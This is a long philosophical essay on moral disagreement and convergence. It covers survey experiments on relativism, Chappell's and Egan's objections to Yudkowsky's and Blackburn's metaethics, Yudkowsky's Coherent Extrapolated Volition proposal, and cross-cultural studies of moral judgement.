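Earlier psychologists had found that most people sound like objectivists. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, about 78% of participants said that one of two people who disagreed about hitting others for no reason was right and the other wrong. Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that participants had assumed both people came from the same culture. Similarly, someone who hears one person call January a winter month and another deny it will probably think one of them is wrong, unless she remembers that January is a summer month in Australia.

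In their first experiment, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about a man named Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. They were told that a classmate thought this was wrong and that someone else thought it was permissible. One group read that this second person was Sam, an ordinary student at their own college. Another group read that it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture. The third group read that it was a Pentar, an alien with no interest in love or friendship, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students also judged a second case, in which a man tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by.

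They then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. In a later experiment, 61 students at the College of Charleston each considered all three judges. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who thinks the act is permissible | Baruch students, who each saw one judge | Charleston students, who each saw all three |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, a fellow student | 5.4 | 5.2 |
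| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The Charleston students gave different answers about the same killing even though they could see that they were doing so. The same pattern appeared more weakly among 151 students in Singapore, where the identity of the judge accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers, compared with 16% at Baruch.

To check whether the students were just being polite about other cultures, the experimenters divided 88 students at Duke University into two groups. One group considered a Mamilon who believed that pasta grows on trees and that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, and tended to agree that someone must be wrong, with an average of 5.5. The other group considered a Mamilon who saw nothing wrong with robbing the Red Cross or breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital, and their average agreement was 3.3.

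Participants might also have taken "wrong" to mean "unreasonable". In the last experiment, 90 Duke students were asked either whether at least one belief must be incorrect or whether at least one judge must lack a good reason for their belief. On moral matters, they were fairly unwilling to say that a belief must be incorrect (2.9) but more willing to say that someone must lack a good reason (4.4). On pasta and Napoleon, the pattern was reversed, with 4.7 for an incorrect belief and 3.0 for lacking a good reason. So the students weren't simply excusing the Mamilon for knowing less.

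In the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), Joshua Knobe, one of the experimenters, explained their hypothesis that people are drawn to relativism to the extent that they open their minds to other perspectives. The hypothesis fits earlier findings that relativists score higher on openness to experience and are better at explaining views they don't share.

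### What lay opinion can show

The students disagreed a good deal, which is not visible in the averages. The Baruch ratings for the Pentar had a standard deviation of 2.3 on a seven-point scale, so many students must have given ratings well away from the average. All six samples consisted of students, most of them taking introductory philosophy.

A more serious problem is that several theories predict a low rating for the Pentar. A relativist would say that each judge may be correct relative to their own values. Yudkowsky would say that the Pentar's word for "permissible" means something else, so both may be correct even if relativism is false. A non-cognitivist might say that neither judgement is the sort of thing that can be incorrect. The results fit the suggestion that beings like the Pebblesorters are a weak case for disagreement, but they don't show which of these explanations the students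 had in mind.

Jennifer Cole Wright, who had worked on the 2011 experiments, and Thomas Pölzler published a study in 2020 with a new design meant to address complaints about the validity of existing measures. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends both on their own beliefs and on the beliefs that prevail in their culture.

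Justin Khoo and Knobe (2018) asked people separately whether two speakers disagreed and whether at least one of them had to be wrong. In some cases of moral conflict, people tended to say that the speakers disagreed but that neither had to be saying anything incorrect. The Moral Twin Earth argument depends on a step from the impression that two speakers disagree to the claim that their statements can't both be true. If ordinary people don't take that step, their impression is compatible with naturalism as well as with Stevenson's and Gibbard's accounts.

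Evidence of this kind can count against claims about what people mean. Mackie, in his error theory, and Smith, in his account of moral argument, both assume that ordinary speakers take moral questions to have objective answers. If many speakers don't, Mackie attributes to them an error they don't make. The evidence threatens Chappell's view less, because his argument requires only that some people mean by "reason" what he does.

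Surveys can't show whether there are objective moral facts. Sarkissian and colleagues point out that people may think a day simply has 24 hours until they consider other planets. They are right to change their minds, because other planets turn at different speeds. But the students who read about the Pentars learned only what Pentars care about, which doesn't show whether a creature that cares only about pentagons is making a mistake.

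## Whether our deepest values could be mistaken

A creature that cares only about pentagons may be making a mistake that it could never discover, and perhaps we are too. We might learn every relevant fact, reason perfectly, and still end up with the wrong values. Chappell thinks an adequate theory of morality has to allow for this. His second objection to Yudkowsky, in the 2011 discussion on LessWrong, was that Yudkowsky's theory rules it out. Roughly:

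1. On Yudkowsky's theory, "right" refers to whatever my fundamental values favour, after some suitable idealisation.
2. If so, I could know this just by understanding how my word gets its meaning.
3. So I could know, without investigating anything, that my fundamental values are right.
4. But I don't know that my fundamental values are right.
5. So the theory misdescribes what "right" means.

I could have this guarantee without knowing what my fundamental values are. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a well-known example of similar knowledge. If I introduce "metre" as the name for the length of a certain stick, I know without measuring it that the stick is a metre long, even if I have no idea whether it would reach my waist.

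A cruder charge is that if my values determine what is right, I can never be wrong about any moral question. Chappell came close to making this charge in 2008, when he wrote that we may suppose there is "no disputing" that the morality of a man called Bob prohibits abortion. Yudkowsky answered that Bob can't tell what his own morality implies just by looking at it. He compared Bob's morality to a Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer. One such machine has only six states and two symbols, but it writes about 4.64 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops, which nobody could tell by glancing at its rules.

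Bob could be mistaken in several ways. He might think that a fetus is aware of the outside world when it isn't. He might have decided that his Christian upbringing shouldn't influence him, and not notice that it still does. Or he might believe that God's word determines what is right, and draw moral conclusions that he would give up if he understood the universe better. Chappell's 2011 objection is compatible with all of this, because it concerns only the values Bob would still hold after correcting such mistakes.

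### The planter and his neighbour

Yudkowsky's defenders made three main replies in 2011: that people know their own values imperfectly, that they haven't worked out everything those values imply, and that they may hear arguments that would change those values. We can test how far these replies go with a hypothetical Virginia planter who defends slavery in 1820 and condemns it thirty years later.

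| His mistake in 1820 | What corrects it | Why Yudkowsky can call it a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| He believes the people he enslaves are content | He reads a book by a man who escaped | He was wrong about the facts |
| He thinks nobody could rightly enslave him, and hasn't noticed that his reasons apply to them too | He thinks the argument through | He hadn't worked out what his values imply |
| He thinks he defends slavery for the sake of public order, but he is mainly afraid of losing money | He examines his motives honestly | He didn't know his own values |
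| He gives no weight to the suffering of strangers | A friend's arguments lead him to care about it | His values in 1820 only approximated those he would hold after hearing such arguments |

The last of these is a change in what the planter values for its own sake, so Yudkowsky can allow for moral progress that goes beyond learning facts. Chappell accepted that the theory leaves room for all these errors, but he thought they were like mistakes about how to achieve an end one already has, because the planter's own standards, fully worked out, were enough to correct each one.

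Suppose the planter's neighbour hears the same arguments and reads the same book. He makes no error of fact or logic, knows his own mind perfectly, and still endorses slavery. Yudkowsky can say that the neighbour acts wrongly, because slavery is wrong according to F, the function Yudkowsky thinks "right" stands for, no matter who practises it. But on Chappell's reading, the neighbour, like the man who took the pill, speaks truly when he says that slavery is right. If he asks whether his values are wrong, the correct answer in his own language is no. We would get the same answer if we asked about our own values, although Chappell thinks we could be as badly mistaken as the neighbour.

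One participant said that Yudkowsky accepts this kind of infallibility in principle but denies that humans have it. A machine with a simple goal and full access to its own program could be certain that pursuing the goal was "right" in the machine's sense. But people deceive themselves, and their values seem to get more complicated the more they think about them. Another participant objected that Yudkowsky wouldn't call the machine's goal right at all, because he doesn't think rightness varies from one agent to another.

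The reply shows that the guarantee has little practical use, since nobody can look up the values it covers. But Chappell's complaint was that the theory provides such a guarantee at all. Yudkowsky used the comparison with Self-PA to warn against claiming one. If Chappell has read him correctly, Yudkowsky could still infer from the meaning of "right" that his own deepest values are not mistaken.

### Whether we can doubt our fully extrapolated wishes

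Chappell thought we could coherently doubt whether even our fully extrapolated wishes would be on the right track. Another participant said he had this doubt about CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal to act on humanity's idealised wishes, even though he wasn't convinced that objective morality exists. He thought finding out what we would want might be a good way to learn about morality, but there were probably better ways. This treats our idealised wishes as evidence about what is right, whereas on Yudkowsky's theory they help determine what "right" refers to.

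One defender of Yudkowsky answered that knowing your fundamental values are right amounts to knowing that your mind carries out some computation. Chappell replied that these can't be the same knowledge, because we know our minds carry out some computation but don't know that our fundamental values are right. Another defender suggested that longing for an external rule to correct your values is just another of your values, so a correct extrapolation would already have taken it into account.

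Yudkowsky answers that if we take away every particular standard, no "pure empty should-ness" is left to ask about. He thinks people who expect something to be left are imagining rightness as a label that somebody could peel off happiness and stick on pain. On this view, when we ask whether our values are right, we can only use some of them to judge the rest.

This argument is convincing for many of the doubts people actually have. Suppose someone proposes that we find out what we would want after a thousand years of reflection in a monastery. We can use our present values to ask whether that reflection would make us wiser or merely strange. The question becomes unclear only if "fully extrapolated" means that we have already made every correction any of our values could recommend, because we would then have no values left that could give us grounds to object to the result.

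A realist can still explain what the question means. Sinhababu, who identifies goodness with pleasure, would say our values were mistaken if we finished reflecting and still didn't want to cover lifeless planets with plants that feel pleasure. Chappell would say our values were mistaken if they favoured things there was no reason to want. Yudkowsky can deny that there are irreducible facts about reasons, but this doesn't show that Chappell's question is meaningless, just as an atheist can deny that God exists and still understand the question of whether God disapproves of us.

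However, that the question seems open is only weak support for Chappell's objection. He described the objection as basically a variation on Moore's open-question argument, which has the same weakness.

### Egan's charge against Blackburn

Academic philosophers have had a similar dispute about Simon Blackburn's theory of quasi-realism. Blackburn thinks that moral judgements express attitudes, and he tries to show that people who accept this can still say most of what realists say about moral truth and error.

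Someone might say, "I believe that eating meat is permissible, but I might be mistaken." It is hard at first to see what she could mean if there is no moral reality to be mistaken about. As Ridge explains in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), Blackburn's answer is that she worries she would abandon the belief if she changed in some way that improved her. For example, she might change her mind if she learned more about how farmers keep pigs, or became more sympathetic to animals.

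Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), agrees that this explains many of our worries about moral error. He argues that it fails for fundamental error. Call a moral belief stable if no improving change would lead the person who holds it to give it up. A fundamental error is a belief that is both stable and mistaken. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For a quasi-realist, to think that one of my moral beliefs might be mistaken is to think that some improving change might lead me to give it up.
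2. If the belief is stable, no improving change would lead me to give it up.
3. So I can't think that one of my own beliefs might be both stable and mistaken.
4. I can think this about other people's beliefs, because I may reject a belief that they would keep through every change that counts as an improvement for them.
5. So I must think that I am immune to a kind of error that other people can make.

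The planter's neighbour illustrates the fourth step. Blackburn can say that the neighbour's beliefs about slavery are false. He doesn't have to say that the neighbour speaks truly in a slightly different language, so he avoids Chappell's complaint that Yudkowsky can't allow for deep moral disagreement. But if I can call the neighbour fundamentally mistaken, it seems arbitrary that I can't wonder whether I am too.

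In *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009), Blackburn denied that quasi-realism commits anyone to this asymmetry. A quasi-realist doesn't have to accept that his stable moral beliefs must be true. He can treat that as a further moral claim, and a remarkably complacent one, and reject it.

Whether this works depends on what counts as an improving change. If it is any change that I would regard as an improvement, I can worry that my sense of improvement is itself defective, as the neighbour's may be. He might think that more sympathy for slaves would make him weak, and so refuse the change that would correct him. But Egan could ask what this worry amounts to when it covers all my standards of improvement at once. On Blackburn's theory, calling a change an improvement also expresses an attitude, and I can draw only on my own. If none of my attitudes could ever lead me to welcome the change,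 it is unclear what attitude I would express by saying that it might be an improvement.

Egan suggests that quasi-realists have no other way to explain moral error, but Ridge disagrees. Outside ethics, we can think we might be mistaken without expecting that anything could change our minds. Someone who guesses that the number of trilobites was even can think she may be wrong, though no discovery will correct her. Her doubt is easy to understand because there was a definite number of trilobites. A quasi-realist has to explain the same kind of doubt about morality without first assuming a moral fact for the doubt to be about.

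Another response is to accept some of what Egan says but deny that it is so bad. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) describes his charge as one of smugness and argues that it is less troubling once we think about smugness as a vice. We usually call people smug when they dismiss criticism and never expect to learn from those who disagree with them. A quasi-realist needn't behave like this. She doesn't know which of her beliefs are stable, so she can't use her supposed immunity to win an argument, and she has every reason to listen to her opponents. This defends her character well, but Egan's objection is about what she can coherently believe, and her theory could still rule out one kind of modesty even if she were modest in every conversation.

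### What each side has to accept

Realists who agree with Chappell have to accept that everything we would ever endorse might be wrong. Carlsmith half-jokingly describes realist friends who have accepted an argument that a vast number of slightly happy lizards would be better than any utopia. They find the prospect a nightmare and say they would choose the utopia if morality allowed it. But they reached this conclusion from principles that seemed plausible to them, so the example doesn't involve a truth they could never come to accept.

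In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, Carlsmith considers the more extreme possibility that you should maximise helium. If what you should do doesn't depend on anything you care about or would ever care about, it seems that it could be completely alien to you in this way. Most realists would answer that there is plainly no reason to maximise helium. They may add that moral truths could not have been otherwise, so helium could not have been what matters. But Chappell also holds that we can't establish this just by knowing what our words mean. He therefore has to rely on his judgement that helium doesn't matter, which, on his own view, could be mistaken even if he would never give it up.

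We also don't know what we would do if we learned that we were fundamentally mistaken. One participant in the 2011 discussion imagined becoming convinced that, according to the correct metaethical theory, he should be content with a machine that rewired his brain so that he enjoyed sitting in a jar. He was fairly sure he would still do whatever he could to prevent it. If most people would react this way, such a discovery might make little difference to how anyone lived. A realist can reply that this is a fact about our motivation, and that we would be failing to do what we ought to do.

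Anti-realists avoid the helium problem because they tie what I should do to values I have or could come to have. But they have to deny that my deepest values might really be wrong, and the neighbour's case makes that denial uncomfortable. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to anti-realism, raises a related difficulty for people who say they will just do whatever seems reasonable in each case, which is that slaveholders could have said the same. He thinks anti-realists still need to explain what makes a policy wrong if ethics comes down to what we decide to do.

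Yudkowsky and Blackburn can say that the errors we should worry about are the kinds the planter made. People who defended slavery were often wrong about the facts, and many had never tried to imagine a slave's life. We probably make similar mistakes now, and both Yudkowsky and Blackburn can explain why we should look for them.

The history of moral reform shows that a society can be badly wrong by standards that its members later accept. Realists sometimes cite this history as evidence that a whole society's values can be mistaken. But whenever people have recognised their own moral errors, some fact, argument or experience changed their minds, so those errors were not fundamental in Egan's sense. If we are making a fundamental error, we should not expect to find any record of people like us discovering it.

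## Whether human values would agree under reflection

The planter's neighbour, who hears every argument against slavery and goes on defending it, is imaginary. If many real people are like him, humans don't share a single standard of rightness, and two people who argue about what is right may be asking about different functions. Yudkowsky hopes that few of us are like the neighbour. In *The Meaning of Right* he says there is good reason to expect agreement among "neurologically intact humans", and good reason to doubt that any present moral disagreement is impossible to resolve.

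He gives two reasons for this hope. The first is that people who argue about morality tend to favour symmetry and simplicity. In his example of the pie, the idea of equal shares will occur to everyone. The second is what he calls the psychological unity of humankind.

### Why complex adaptations are nearly universal

Yudkowsky explains this idea in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, an essay from June 2008. A complex adaptation is an organ or ability that needs many genes working together. The argument runs roughly as follows:

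1. Complex adaptations evolve one gene at a time.
2. Suppose that gene B is useful only to creatures that also have gene A. While A is rare, B does most of its carriers no good, because sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes in every generation.
3. So natural selection strongly favours B only after A has become nearly universal.
4. The same is true of gene C, which needs both A and B, and of every later gene.
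5. So by the time an adaptation depends on many genes, nearly every member of the species has it.

LessWrong's entry *human universal* gives an example with six genes, each carried independently by 10% of the population. The chance that one individual has all six is 1 in a million, so the genes almost never work together. If 90% of the population carried each gene, about 53% of individuals would have all six, and at 99% about 94% would. All birds therefore have wings, though their feathers may differ in smoothness.

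The argument allows for differences between people. In their 1990 article *On Universality and Uniqueness*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that evolution produces both a universal human nature and the genetic differences between individuals. But those differences should mostly be simple, like differences in how smooth birds' feathers are.

The LessWrong entry applies this to the brain. It says people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. It adds that the American anthropologist Donald Brown listed more than a hundred traits found in every culture anthropologists have studied.

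### From shared brains to shared values

This is a good argument that human brains have the same basic design, but people with the same design can still have different values.

One reason is that the purpose of a shared ability may be to learn things that vary. Nearly every child can learn a language, but children in Kyoto and Cairo learn different ones. If evolution gave us an ability to absorb the moral code of the people around us, everyone could have that ability and still learn different codes.

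Simple inherited differences may also matter more for values than for wings. Imagine two sisters who both care about honesty and loyalty. Their brother has stolen from his employer, and the police ask them where he was. One sister cares slightly more about honesty and tells the truth, while the other cares slightly more about loyalty and lies. They have the same concerns and know the same facts, but a small difference in how strongly they hold those concerns leads them to opposite answers.

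People with identical drives can still come into conflict. If everyone favours their own children or nation, they all have the same psychology but want different people to win.

A single gene can also switch a complex adaptation on or off. Men and women carry most of the same genes, but one gene on the Y chromosome starts the development of a male body. So everyone could carry the genes for a complex ability even if it never develops in some of them. This could be true of psychopaths, who show little empathy or remorse.

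### One standard for each speaker

If people's values would still differ after reflection, Yudkowsky's theory seems to give each speaker a separate standard, as Chappell objected in the case of Bob and Jane. Suppose we call what Eliezer's function approves "E-right" and what Jane's function approves "J-right". Yudkowsky could reject the label "E-right" as he rejected "h-right", because his function doesn't mention him. But this wouldn't show that he and Jane use the same function.

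Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's view, largely accepts the point. It ties rightness to the extrapolated volition of a given person speaking at a given time, roughly what that person would want with more knowledge, more arguments and better self-understanding. It also says that people probably don't all embody the same moral question. On this version, E-right and J-right could differ even if Eliezer and Jane are both neurologically intact.

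Yudkowsky could instead say, as Jackson and Pettit do, that a whole community determines what "right" stands for. A speaker with unusual values would then be using the same word as everyone else and could be wrong by the community's standard. But this helps only if most of the community would agree after reflection, and two communities might still have different standards.

The choice between these versions matters for the psychopath in *The Meaning of Right*, who insists on having the whole pie. Yudkowsky says we may have to tell him that fairness means a third each, whether or not he can be persuaded. His claim that he should have it all may be true in his language if his own brain determines what his words mean, but it is false if the community determines their meaning.

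There is some evidence that psychopaths understand the common standard. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, asked 109 prisoners to separate moral wrongs from acts that only break a convention. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they did this. But the task did not measure whether they would care about the difference after further reflection.

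Yudkowsky limits his claim to neurologically intact people, but psychopaths may count as intact if the word means "free of injury or disease". In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that some of them follow an evolved strategy of exploiting others, which works only while few people use it. If so, their brains are working as natural selection shaped them to, and they still don't share our values. Defining "intact" as "able to be moved by our moral arguments" would exclude them, but it would also make agreement among intact people true by definition.

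### What coherent extrapolated volition extrapolates

Before he wrote his essays on metaethics, Yudkowsky (2004) considered how to combine many people's wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he asked what a superintelligent machine should do if its builders didn't trust their own moral opinions. He proposed that it should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

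In the simplest case, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is really in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

Other cases require more than correcting a fact. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, the memory of his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

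He describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become less reliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Fred might turn out to want any of several things, depending on chance or on choices he hasn't made.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

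Coherence is strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong objections. So a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, that might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but not filling our lives with them.

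He expected a good deal of agreement. Some disputes result from mistakes about facts, others from poor reasoning or from impulses that people wish they didn't have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Catholics and Protestants in Belfast wanted opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi did, reinforce each other.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine that Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither exists, their desires might converge "to some degree". The example assumes that atheism is true, and Johnny and Abir might come to want different things in place of worship. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open how far people's values would converge.

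Learning facts can also lead people to disagree. Two villagers may oppose a dam, one because she thinks it will flood her neighbours' farms and the other because he loves the wild river. If they learn that the farms are safe, she may start to support the dam while he still opposes it. Some of our present moral agreement may likewise rest on factual mistakes.

### What happens when wishes conflict

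Where people's extrapolated wishes differ, the machine is supposed to leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but differ about pizza toppings, so the machine protects them and lets them choose their own toppings. If humanity turns out not to want anything in the required sense, Yudkowsky says the machine should stop safely rather than invent an answer.

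Yudkowsky also considered a harder conflict, in which only 20% of people are kind, or would become kind on reflection. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. The selfish majority would lose nothing, and the rest would be horrified. He called this "a real possibility". He refused to write a list of rights into the plan to exclude it, because he thought that he would get some of the rights wrong and that the programmers would be imposing their own morality on everyone else. Instead, he was prepared to let someone inspect the result and refuse to go ahead.

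The result can depend on how one combines wishes as well as on what people wish for. Suppose that people bargain over the future, and that if they can't agree, a lottery will make one of them dictator. Suppose also that 1% of them would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery is worth at most

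0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to everyone else. They would be better off with nothing. The malicious 1% could therefore demand control of all the world's resources in return for not creating the hell. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and accepts it as a sufficient reason not to bargain on those terms.

### Why CEV is not a definition of "right"

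Yudkowsky doesn't accept that "right" simply means "whatever humanity's CEV would choose". That definition would make torture right in the world where 80% of people voted for it. In the 2004 paper, he says that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it. He also says he would refuse to help people get some things even if they all coherently wanted them.

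CEV is a procedure for people who must decide together and don't want to force their values on others. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept a machine programmed with the other's figure, but both might accept one that worked out the mass from evidence. People with different values could likewise agree to the procedure before knowing what it will recommend.

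Yudkowsky's account of rightness is closer to extrapolating one person's values than to CEV, which extrapolates humanity's. In 2004 he wrote that he could only take the answer he would give if he knew more and thought better, and "call it the right answer". That answer would match humanity's CEV if everyone's extrapolated values agreed, but otherwise CEV might produce a fair compromise that some people could correctly call wrong.

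### Moral themes across cultures

Anthropologists have found that some moral themes are very widespread. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property.

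In 961 of 962 cases, the record described the behaviour as morally good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired a man for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of others. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, but not all appeared in every one.

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry (2024) extended this work in *Moral Universals*, using a computer to search for words related to the seven values. They added 196 societies, for a total of 256, and again found most of the values in most societies. This method covers far more text than human readers could manage, but a word count doesn't show whether people were praising loyalty or complaining about it.

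Both studies measure shared themes. They show that nearly everyone values bravery and property, but not what people do when the two conflict, as they did in Chuuk. They also don't show that people extend these values to strangers. People in a slaveholding society could help their relatives, return favours and respect property while counting slaves as property.

### Moral priorities across cultures

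Researchers can learn more about people's priorities by making them choose. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

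The strength of these preferences varied between countries. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere. People from countries with a weaker rule of law were less inclined to sacrifice a pedestrian for crossing illegally. Respondents chose to take part, and young, educated men were overrepresented, so a representative sample might have shown larger or smaller differences between countries.

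*Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions* (Awad et al., 2020) reports how 70,000 people in 42 countries answered three versions of the trolley problem. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. The table gives the share who accepted the sacrifice.

| Version | How the one person dies | Accepted the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | A switch sends the trolley down a side track where he is standing | 81% |
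| Loop | The side track rejoins the main one, and his body stops the trolley | 72% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes him off a bridge into its path | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries, which suggests that a common feature of human psychology makes pushing a man seem worse than redirecting a trolley. But the percentages differed considerably between countries, and the whole sample split almost evenly on the footbridge case, so people can find the same thing troubling and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

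Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary judgements in *Everyday Norms Have Become More Permissive Over Time and Vary Across Cultures*. They asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. Societies that gave more weight to care and liberty than to purity were generally more permissive, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that could bother other people.

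These three studies measure people's current priorities and find both common patterns and differences. A year of discussion might lead a Japanese and a French respondent who disagree about the self-driving car to agree, and respondents who agree now might later disagree.

### Whether argument brings people together

Experiments on deliberation come closer to what Yudkowsky needs. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought about 500 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend, in a project called America in One Room. The participants read balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups with moderators and questioned experts. Afterwards, Republicans and Democrats were closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply, and a control group did not show the same change. But the proposals were about policy on issues such as immigration and health care, so people may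 have changed their beliefs about what those policies would do without changing their values.

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) tested a moral argument more directly in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* They assigned 1,332 students to read a philosophy article on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then discuss it for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The share of the meat group's campus meals that contained meat also fell, from 52% to 45%.

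A short argument can change what people think and what they buy, but this one increased disagreement among the students by bringing them closer to an even split. Further discussion might have led them to agree, or they might have stayed divided.

Pontus Strimling and colleagues (2019) studied a longer period, 44 years of American polls, in *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change*. They found that positions with better support from arguments about harm and fairness became more popular among both liberals and conservatives. This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's hope, since people who disagree politically were moving in the same direction. But the polls cover only one country, whose people read much of the same news, and pressure to conform could have contributed to the shift.

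Professional philosophers have had more practice at moral reflection than almost anyone, and they still disagree. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 32% favoured theories based on duties, 31% favoured theories based on consequences, and 37% favoured theories based on virtues, with some choosing more than one. On the footbridge case, in which pushing a man to his death would save five others, 56% said not to push him and 22% said to push him.

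The kind of reflection philosophers practise may not be enough to produce agreement. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order in which philosophers read the trolley cases influenced their answers about as much as it did other academics'. Encouraging them to think longer didn't reduce the effect. Yudkowsky could reply that the order wouldn't influence an ideal reasoner, and that philosophers get more credit for original arguments than for agreeing. Both points are fair and explain why the evidence against convergence is weak, but neither is evidence for convergence.

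None of these studies gives people all the facts and every argument, then follows them until their values stop changing. Nobody could run that experiment, and even if somebody could, the result might depend on the order in which people heard the arguments.

### Full, partial and no convergence

If everyone's values would converge fully, E-right and J-right would be the same property. Bob and Jane's dispute about abortion would have an answer, and at least one of them would be wrong by a standard they both already use. The Pebblesorters presumably agree with one another too, and a common evolutionary history could explain human agreement as well as the explanation moral realists might give, that everyone had discovered the truth.

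The evidence fits partial convergence better. After reflection, people might share a core of moral views, such as that killing people for fun is wrong and returning favours is good, while a range of other cases stays undecided. Yudkowsky could say that there is no fact about whether it is right to push the man off the footbridge, as Boyd says about some borderline cases of health, or that pushing him is E-right but not J-right. Either way, people could still be wrong about everything in the core.

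How much this matters depends on which questions fall outside the core. Disagreement about trolley problems is tolerable, since few people will ever face such a choice. But reflection might also leave people divided about how much animals or distant strangers count, and the shared standard would then not settle questions that affect billions of lives.

If human values wouldn't converge at all, there would be as many standards as there are stable sets of values. People would then differ from one another as humans differ from the Pebblesorters, except that they would all use the same word for their different standards. Chappell would conclude that many people could reflect forever and still be wrong.
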